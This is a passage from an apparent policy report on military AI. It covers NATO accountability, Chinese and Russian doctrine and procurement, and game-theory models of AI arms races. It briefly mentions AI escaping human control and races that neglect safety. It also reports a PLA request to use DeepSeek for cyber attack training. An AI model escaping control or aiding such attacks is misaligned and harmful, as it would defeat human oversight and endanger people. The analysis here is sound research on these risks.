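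The principles are weakest when American forces bring their own software to a joint operation. Suppose US staff use the American version of Maven to propose a target and ask a Dutch aircraft to strike it. The Dutch can refuse under their own rules, but neither they nor the review board can require the Americans to show how the software chose the target. If the Dutch have only five minutes to act, they will have to trust their ally or decline.

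More openness would help outsiders judge whether NATO keeps its promises. The alliance could start by publishing the self-assessment for Maven, which it doesn't appear to have done. But even that decision might need the agreement of all 32 members, including the United States.

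## Military AI in China and Russia

American and NATO planners who call for faster adoption of AI are mostly thinking of two rivals, China and Russia. China treats AI as the next stage in modernising its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and looks to civilian suppliers for much of the technology. Russia began with large ambitions and a weak electronics industry, and since 2022 it has mostly fielded what it needed for the war in Ukraine.

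### What Chinese texts call for

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is mostly about science and industry and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A short military passage calls for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and weapons, and for military and civilian researchers to share their results.

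Two years later, the government's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". It said that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and warned of a growing "technological generation gap". Military AI was therefore partly a way to catch up. Some Chinese authors now hope it will put China ahead. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that AI should help create "a new generational gap" with developed countries' forces, in China's favour.

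*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research institute RAND, reviews more than 100 articles, including Fu's. According to the review, Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, divides military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation connects the weapons and collects their data. Intelligentisation uses AI to handle that data and automate some of the weapons. For an artillery unit, mechanisation might mean self-propelled guns, informatisation would mean target coordinates sent over a network, and intelligentisation would mean software that works out which gun should fire at which target.

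China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI shapes command, weapons and operations. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that China's National Defense University made it the main model of future war in the 2020 edition of its strategy textbook. The textbook affects what officers learn, but it doesn't show what PLA units can do.

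PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, presents military intelligentisation as something no army can avoid. Its October article on the direction of this change, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. In November, the newspaper's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) described AI as changing how wars are won, at every step of an operation.

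Much of this writing is about speed. Wang and colleagues found that the newspaper ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains, and Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills". In August 2026, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian argued in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises the article.

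Speed is so important to the PLA because it expects to win by paralysing an enemy, striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold the enemy's forces together. This theory is called system destruction warfare. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, which uses AI to find the weak points. An American carrier group, for instance, depends on satellites, radar aircraft and data links. The PLA might try to blind the aircraft and jam the links so that even undamaged ships could no longer fight together. AI could help it work out which link mattered most and notice when the Americans had restored it.

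China's enemies could use the same theory against it. As Chinese weapons come to rely on shared data and computing, they have more to gain by attacking those resources. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University have warned that adversaries might strike computing centres or power plants.

### The five-year plan for 2026–2030

China's legislature adopted the country's fifteenth five-year plan in March 2026. Under the defence chapters, the PLA is to pursue mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together, and to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent forces and on ways to counter them. The chapters also call for better use of military data and for an "intelligent military system".

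Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies several of these items as new to five-year plans under Xi. The plan also has a new subsection on military governance, which covers budgets, purchasing and the supervision of large projects. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, by Nishanth P, describes the move to intelligentised warfare as the plan's military priority. Still, the plan sets numerical targets for forest cover and water use but none for military AI, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in 2030 whether the PLA succeeded.

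Tang treats the plan's repetition of old orders as a sign that those orders failed. The plan again calls for civilian technology to reach the armed forces faster, this time through "green channels" that bypass the usual barriers. PLA Daily had complained as early as 2019 that civilian participation was slow or had stalled in some regions. Tang thinks the leadership is more likely to succeed now because it has backed the plan with detailed regulations and purged senior officers. Officers may be more obedient as a result, but developing new technology requires trying things that might fail, and officers who have seen their superiors purged have good reason to avoid that risk.

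Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, when he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). "Gradually" suggests that he doesn't think the PLA has one yet. Hegseth's strategy, by contrast, sets deadlines in days.

### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

From 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. The policy aims to join the civilian and defence sectors more closely, and especially to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. Officials now use the term less in public, but the policy continues.

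China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys much of its AI through ordinary tenders. It publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and it announces a winner. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected thousands of these documents. In an early study of procurement records from 2020, CSET identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records, or about one in 200.

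*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 bidders, 1,560 won contracts. Eleven of the 15 biggest suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, and China Electronics Technology Group was among the leaders. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

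The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16% increase, although its own counts give 20%. The 2,090 contracts with a published price were small, averaging about $256,000 and totaling $535.5 million. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million.

These records probably exaggerate the role of private firms. They leave out secret contracts, which presumably include the most sensitive weapons and which the PLA would have more reason to give to companies it already trusts. A firm that reports no state ownership may also have hidden ties to the state. But a small public contract can lead to better-paid secret work, so the records may show only the start of some relationships.

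Requests give a better idea of what the PLA wants than awards do. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Many were for decision-support software, including tools to predict unrest abroad from news and social media. Others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, or to make and recognise deepfakes. One described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system.

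The PLA may never have received some of the tools it requested. The original documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check its examples.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Chinese military units can also get AI without buying it from its developer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its models, so it could not hold the PLA to usage limits like those Anthropic set for the Pentagon. Military contractors usually integrate the model into a larger system.

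The PLA quickly sought to use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, in January 2025. By March, a PLA unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber training range that could perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based tool to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests covered propaganda and commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

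It is hard to tell how widely the Chinese military uses DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents that named the model in six months of 2025. Reuters saw a dozen military tenders from that year that indicated its use, compared with one for Alibaba's rival model Qwen, but could not verify every tender that Jamestown had found. Both counts support a preference for DeepSeek, but they don't measure how well the model works once a unit has it.

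Chinese researchers had earlier used an American model, Meta's Llama, in the same way. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, the version they adapted for intelligence and mission support.

The records also show that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on radar and infrared signatures. Sixteen chips are enough for a research team to run existing models but far too few to train a frontier model. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to Сизов. McFaul and Bresnick cite such requests in arguing for tighter export controls, but they acknowledge that the documents can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

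### The obstacles Chinese authors name

Chinese military authors are often frank about technical problems, and their main complaint is a lack of data. China last fought a major war in 1979, so the PLA has few recordings of modern combat to train models on. Wang and colleagues found that these writers are particularly concerned about air combat and the undersea environment, where sensors work badly and datasets are scarce. They also collected the remedies these writers suggest.

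| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Too little real data | More collection, simulated data and models that learn from fewer examples |
| Officers who don't understand AI | Standard courses and a library of worked cases |
| More recommendations than a commander can weigh | Options arranged to suit the user and the stage of the decision |
| Hidden backdoors and malicious code | Tools to detect attacks and ratings of each system's weak points |

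Simulated data is the most convenient remedy but perhaps the least reliable. A simulator can only reproduce what its designers believe about, for example, how an American submarine behaves, so a model trained on its data could do very well in exercises but fail at sea.

Better testing might reveal such faults before a war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study of 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, lists testing among the problems that Chinese defence experts raise. Testing evidently remains a problem, since Xi called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" in his July 2026 speech.

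Many Chinese authors also doubt that commanders should trust AI's results, mostly for reasons an American officer might also give. Some in the RAND review expect AI to change the fog of war rather than remove it, because an enemy could feed the software fake signals, maps and videos. Others fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the software's explanations. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College points out that a model can't take responsibility for a decision. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found similar worries about malfunctions, biased data and manipulation.

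Chips are another limit on China's military AI. Bresnick has argued that China still depends on foreign semiconductors for its most demanding AI work. Many of the procurement records require Chinese technology, but others specify Nvidia, which suggests that domestic chips do not meet every need.

The PLA openly criticises its officers for "five incapables", which include failing to judge a situation, to understand their superiors' intent and to make decisions on their own. It hopes that decision-support software will make up for these weaknesses. The political system helps produce them, because commanders share authority with political commissars and party committees take the major decisions. The five-year plan begins its defence section with the party's "absolute leadership". Party control is a more delicate subject than officers' failings, and Chinese officers cannot easily write about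 it as a cause of poor judgement.

Bresnick thinks that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from getting the full benefit of AI software that helps commanders plan. A tool that gives a battalion commander a plan in seconds saves little time if a committee must approve the plan. The software could also strengthen central control, because a distant headquarters would see what the battalion sees and could decide for it. The party might prefer that, but the battalion would be helpless if an enemy cut its link to headquarters.

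Wang and colleagues found little discussion in Chinese military journals of some dangers that Western authors often raise, such as AI escaping human control or accidental escalation. Their review covered only open publications from January 2024 to July 2025, so it does not show that nobody in the PLA thinks about these dangers.

### What the Pentagon reports

The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), was released on 23 December 2025. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes its main theme as progress despite upheaval. The Pentagon concludes that purges and investigations have not stopped the PLA from advancing towards its 2027 centenary goals, which include the ability to fight over Taiwan.

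The Pentagon reports that China has been catching up in generative AI models (DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, 2025). It also finds that limits on advanced processors have held back China's AI industry, although smugglers have probably supplied American chips to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The Pentagon emphasises how fast the PLA is improving, whereas Chinese officers tend to write about what it still lacks. Both can be right, because an army can improve quickly and still have too little data and too few officers who understand AI. The Pentagon can draw on classified intelligence, so it may know of programmes that never appear in a public tender. But it can't publish everything it knows, and it has a reason to stress the threat because it is writing for the people who set its budget.

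Chinese writers have mixed motives too. An engineer who wants money for a new dataset has reason to describe a shortage, and a general writing in a party newspaper has reason to praise Xi's programme and perhaps to impress foreign readers. None of them is allowed to reveal secret weapons or failures. Their complaints about data and training are the most believable part of what they publish, because these complaints appear in many journals and are embarrassing to make.

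### Russia's ambitions and its industry

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly on the technology and that Russia would share what it learned, but people often quote the first remark as a declaration of intent.

Russia has never looked close to leading in military AI. In 2018 it tested the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, in Syria, where the vehicle repeatedly lost contact with its operators. The defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, the year that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought much heavier sanctions. Russia has no factory that can make advanced chips. Its digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, left the country in 2022.

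Russian engineers depend on foreign parts. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a V2U, the attack drone at the centre of the dispute about full autonomy, and found a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia processor. Such processors are hard to keep out of Russia because they are sold for civilian robots and cameras. They can run a small vision model on a drone, but Russia would need far more compute to build its own frontier models.

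The war in Ukraine has changed how Russia organises its military more than it has changed Russia's military AI. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a centre that develops drone tactics and sends its own units to hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. That December, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and in November 2025 an officer in the branch said that Russia had formed it.

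Russia also countered jamming without AI. From 2024 it used large numbers of drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable as they fly, so the pilot keeps a clear picture without a radio link. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it is cheap and requires neither training data nor a fast processor. Russia's armed forces seem to adopt AI where it solves an immediate problem at the front, such as keeping a drone on target in the last seconds of flight, and to use simpler technology where they can.

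The war gives Russia a huge amount of recent combat data, which Chinese officers say they lack. But Russia has much less computing power than China and fewer engineers to exploit the data.

### American policy as Beijing and Moscow describe it

Chinese officials present their military AI as a response to the United States. In the 2019 white paper, they accused Washington of provoking competition among major countries and undermining "global strategic stability" by expanding its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces. Shi Haiming and colleagues, at the National University of Defense Technology, warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons could start an arms race. They expected these weapons to make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States, to intervene abroad, because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers.

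After Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, an official PLA social media account cautioned the United States against "opening Pandora's box", as Wang and colleagues report. A month later, a PLA unit in Anhui asked for DeepSeek to help with cyberattacks. The criticism was at least partly propaganda, since the PLA wanted Chinese companies to do the same kind of work it objected to an American company doing.

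The fear behind the criticism may still be sincere. A Chinese planner who takes seriously President Trump's promise of "technical overmatch" in NSPM-11 has to assume that the United States would use that advantage in a crisis over Taiwan. To Beijing, American limits on chip sales look like an attempt to keep China weak as well as a precaution against military use. In a press release translated by CSET, China's government also rejects the American accusation that Chinese companies copied US models by distillation.

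Russia's complaints are broader and less about particular weapons. Its 2023 foreign policy concept calls the United States the main organiser of a Western "anti-Russian policy". In November 2023, Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Western dominance of the technology would be dangerous, because models trained on Western data could ignore or erase Russian culture. Trump's officials have made a somewhat similar objection to what they see as other people's ideology in AI models.

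In May 2024 Putin and Xi issued a joint statement against the use of technological monopolies to hold back AI development in other countries. The complaint is more pressing for Russia, which can't make the processors its drones use, than for China, which has its own chip industry and some of the world's best open-weight models.

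## Why rivalry pushes states to build military AI

Chinese and American officials each describe their country's military AI as a response to the other's programmes, and both may be sincere. Two governments can build a lot of military AI even if each would prefer a world with less of it. A few simple models show how this happens and when restraint could last.

### When it pays to hold back

In a simple model of rivalry, two states must each decide whether to build a new AI weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one builds, it gains an advantage and scores 4, while its rival scores 0. If both build, neither gains an advantage and both bear the expense, so each scores 2.

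If its rival doesn't build, a state scores 4 by building and 3 by not building. If its rival builds, it scores 2 by building and 0 by not building. Building is therefore the better choice in either case, so both states build and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if the weapon also endangers its owner, for instance by firing on friendly troops. If this risk lowers each builder's score by 1.5 points, a state scores only 2.5 by building alone, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does. If the rival builds, the state still does better to build, because it scores 0.5 instead of 0. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but may run off after a rabbit. Mutual restraint can last in a stag hunt because neither state gains by ending it alone,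 but mutual building can last for the same reason.

| Cost of the risk to a builder | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma: both build |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Stag hunt: both hold back or both build |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Both hold back |

The choice in a stag hunt depends on trust. With the scores in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind would be a disaster, scoring −3 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 87.5% sure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States would be safe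 even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

Even a prisoner's dilemma allows restraint if the same states face it repeatedly. With the scores above, a state that cheats gets 4 once, but only 2 in every later round if its rival responds by building permanently. It therefore gains nothing by cheating if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. If it can hide its weapon for two rounds, that chance has to be at least 71%. Software is easy to hide, so restraint in military AI needs either a high chance of further rounds or inspections that detect cheating quickly.

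Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that recommended building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly argues that "speed wins" by comparing American speed with American delay, but not with a slower pace on both sides.

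### Which game is AI?

Most recent work on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, not drones or targeting software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses to improve safety loses security immediately, while the danger from an unsafe system comes later, so both states race, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

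In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would risk war between the great powers and loss of control over the AI. States that put survival first should therefore prefer joint restraint if they can trust each other. They call this a trust dilemma, which is much the same as a stag hunt.

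Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that both can be right under different conditions. In their model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which removes the risk. If the states are nearly level and fear each other more than the catastrophe, they race. If the catastrophe looks worse to them, whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other to do the same. If it looks worse still, both pause even without trust. In another outcome, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

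The 15% figure is the model's weakest part because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers guessed at risks nobody has measured. But the direction of the result is plausible, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model for RAND, countries speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

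These results are less encouraging for ordinary military AI. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers as much as anyone. A drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier mostly harms people near the battlefield, so the government that built it suffers less from its mistakes. The race to build drones and targeting software is therefore probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the race to build superintelligence is.

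The states' choices may also affect each other. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it can't treat their behaviour as fixed when choosing its best response.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's two tests

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. States often cannot protect themselves as harmlessly as a householder who puts bars on the windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary warned that this fleet could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain.

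Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

For the first test, he asked whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack. In cyber operations, the answer depends on how much people spend. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when investment is high. An intelligence agency that constantly checks its own code may therefore become safer as AI improves, while a small water company that checks nothing becomes an easier target.

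Who gets the tools first also matters. Software that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI can shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways. A defender that gets a model like Claude Mythos a month before its enemy can use the time to repair its networks, but if the enemy gets the model first, it can use that month to break in. Even a government with purely defensive aims therefore has a reason to race for the best model.

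The evidence from drones is mixed too. Cheap drones make it dangerous for troops to cross open ground, which should help whoever already holds it. But Ukraine also used drones in Operation Spiderweb to hit airfields deep inside Russia.

Jervis also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait. AI may make waiting more dangerous. A force that depends on shared data and computing could lose much of its strength if an enemy destroyed the links between its units, as Chinese theorists of system destruction warfare hope to do. If both sides depend on such links, each has a reason to strike before it loses its own.

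Nuclear weapons reduce this pressure. Jervis argued that if each side can retaliate after a first strike, neither has to match every new weapon the other builds. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, partly because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks. If they are right, a great power that fell behind in AI might lose influence or a regional war, but it would probably survive. A score of 0 would then be fairer than −3 for being left behind in the stag hunt above.

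AI does worse on Jervis's other test, which is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in interwar disarmament talks, thought they couldn't be. A weapon, he said, was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". But Jervis thought immobility was the clearest sign of a defensive weapon, because a fort or a fixed gun can't invade anyone. Weapons that can move with an army are harder to judge. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops.

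Satellite photographs cannot show whether military software is meant for attack or defence. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and a drone may need only a change of settings to start choosing its own targets. The equipment that runs the software is a better guide to its purpose. An image-recognition model in a fixed air-defence battery cannot take territory, but the same model in a long-range drone could help destroy an airfield.

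If states could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they could recognise which of their rivals were peaceful, have warning of an attack, and agree to ban the offensive weapons. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and suggests new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Separating those uses may be no easier than separating attack from defence, since businesses use Claude for office work and the US military has used it inside Maven.

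### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also worked on weather forecasting, described the build-up between two rivals with a pair of equations. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two states' levels of arms, or their spending on arms, and t is time.
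- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels rise or fall.
- k and l measure fear, meaning how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure how strongly the burden of a state's own arms holds it back.
- g and h stand for grievances, which make a state arm even if its rival has nothing. A negative number means goodwill.

Suppose a = b = 1, k = l = 0.8 and g = h = 10, and both states start with no arms. At first, grievance alone makes each add arms at a rate of 10 a year. When both reach 25, fear adds 20 a year, grievance adds 10 and the burden subtracts 25, so arms grow by only 5 a year. At 50 each, the sum is 40 + 10 − 50 = 0, and the build-up stops.

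If k and l rise to 1.1, each side's arms grow by 55 − 50 + 10 = 15 a year when both have 50, and by 20 a year when both have 100. The build-up keeps getting faster and has no limit. With grievances on both sides, it settles down only if a × b is greater than k × l, or roughly if the burden outweighs the fear.

One nervous state can cause both to build more arms. If k is 1.1 but l stays at 0.8, the build-up still stops, but at 175 for the nervous state and 150 for its rival, instead of 50 each. Reducing hostility lowers the final levels proportionally, so halving both grievances in the first example would halve each state's level to 25.

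Jervis's first test helps explain why k and l are large or small. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer ten new enemy weapons with fewer than ten of its own, and its rival can respond with fewer still. When attack has the advantage, the reactions are larger. Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, because governments then expected whoever attacked to win quickly.

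President Trump's promise of "technical overmatch" in NSPM-11 amounts to a high value of k, since a state that insists on a large lead must add more than its rival. China could adopt the same aim, but the two countries can't both succeed. If a and b were still 1, the equations would predict growth without limit. Cheap software might also weaken the brakes. Unlike a second battleship, a second copy of a targeting program costs almost nothing, although the chips that run it are still expensive.

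Richardson's equations are more useful for explaining what makes an arms build-up unstable than for predicting what a government will do next. Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that the states in Richardson's model never make a choice. He also objects that models based on the prisoner's dilemma give states no option to use the weapons they build.

### Trading safety for speed

Richardson's equations describe how much states build but not how carefully they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the incentive to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids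 disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so a team with complete enmity (1) considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. With complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful, the follower could overtake it by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success. At 0.2, the follower would have to abandon safety entirely to draw level, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

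If the enmity is halved to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, which cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. The follower could still catch up by dropping its safety to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader has a 0.4 chance of success and the follower values that success at 0.5. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 with an enmity of 0.5 would therefore allow complete safety.

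The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. For two teams with complete enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are almost equally capable have the most reason to skimp on precautions. However, when enmity is low and precautions matter more than skill, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

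Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also affects the outcome, but it matters less as the race becomes more "decisive". A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Except in highly decisive races, the risk is lower when states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, because some states learn that they are too far apart to be worth racing.

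Whether governments should reveal how advanced their AI is depends on how much luck matters. Arbel and Tokson write that AI companies change places on the leaderboards every month, which suggests that small leads in AI are not very decisive. If so, more openness would probably reduce the danger. Openness would be less wise if governments believed a lead of a few weeks could decide the race.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's carelessness also affects safety. This suits military AI better than the original model does, because both sides in a war use their weapons and faulty software on either side could cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness has a greater effect on safety.

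A state that is behind may be more cautious than people expect. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if such a state is fairly weak, or if the two sides are only moderately hostile, it will not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

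The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's move was fairly robust, but the effect of being behind was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players in a short game are also a poor stand-in for a defence ministry, but the results fit the idea that people cut corners on safety because they fear losing, even if they don't enjoy taking risks.

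### Pressures at home

States arm partly because of rivalry abroad and partly because of domestic pressure. In Richardson's equations, domestic pressure would act like a grievance, pushing a state to build more weapons even if its rival did nothing.

Companies that sell AI gain from the build-up and from the fear behind it. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who invoked the race with China to argue against separate AI laws in each American state. Advertisements supporting a ten-year ban on such laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Jervis noted in 1978 that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes cooperation especially hard, because a government that values weapons for the jobs and profits they bring will want them whatever its rival does.

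The armed services also compete with one another. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force developed separate intermediate-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor, with much the same range. Hegseth's AI strategy could encourage similar duplication by ranking the services' AI projects against one another. A service that lets another take the lead in drones may lose money and missions to it. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring these programmes together, but it also gives the services a reason to show results before someone else takes over.

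Politicians rarely lose votes by warning about a rival. At a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, Andrew Yang said the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", as Foreign Policy (2019) reported. Since then, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has used the race to argue for light regulation, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will "fall behind everywhere". Proposing restraint is riskier, because opponents can blame any later Chinese success on that restraint.

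Fear of surprise has a similar effect on officials. Assuming the worst about a rival seems prudent because overestimating it wastes money, but underestimating it may lose a war. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail (quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues).

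Budgets and deadlines can make armed forces cut corners even without pressure from a foreign rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

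China has some of the same pressures. State-owned defence companies and more than a thousand other suppliers want contracts, and officers advance by supporting Xi Jinping's plans for the armed forces. Xi has promised a modern army, so he can't easily be seen to fall behind, even without competitive national elections.

### Finish lines, prizes and governments

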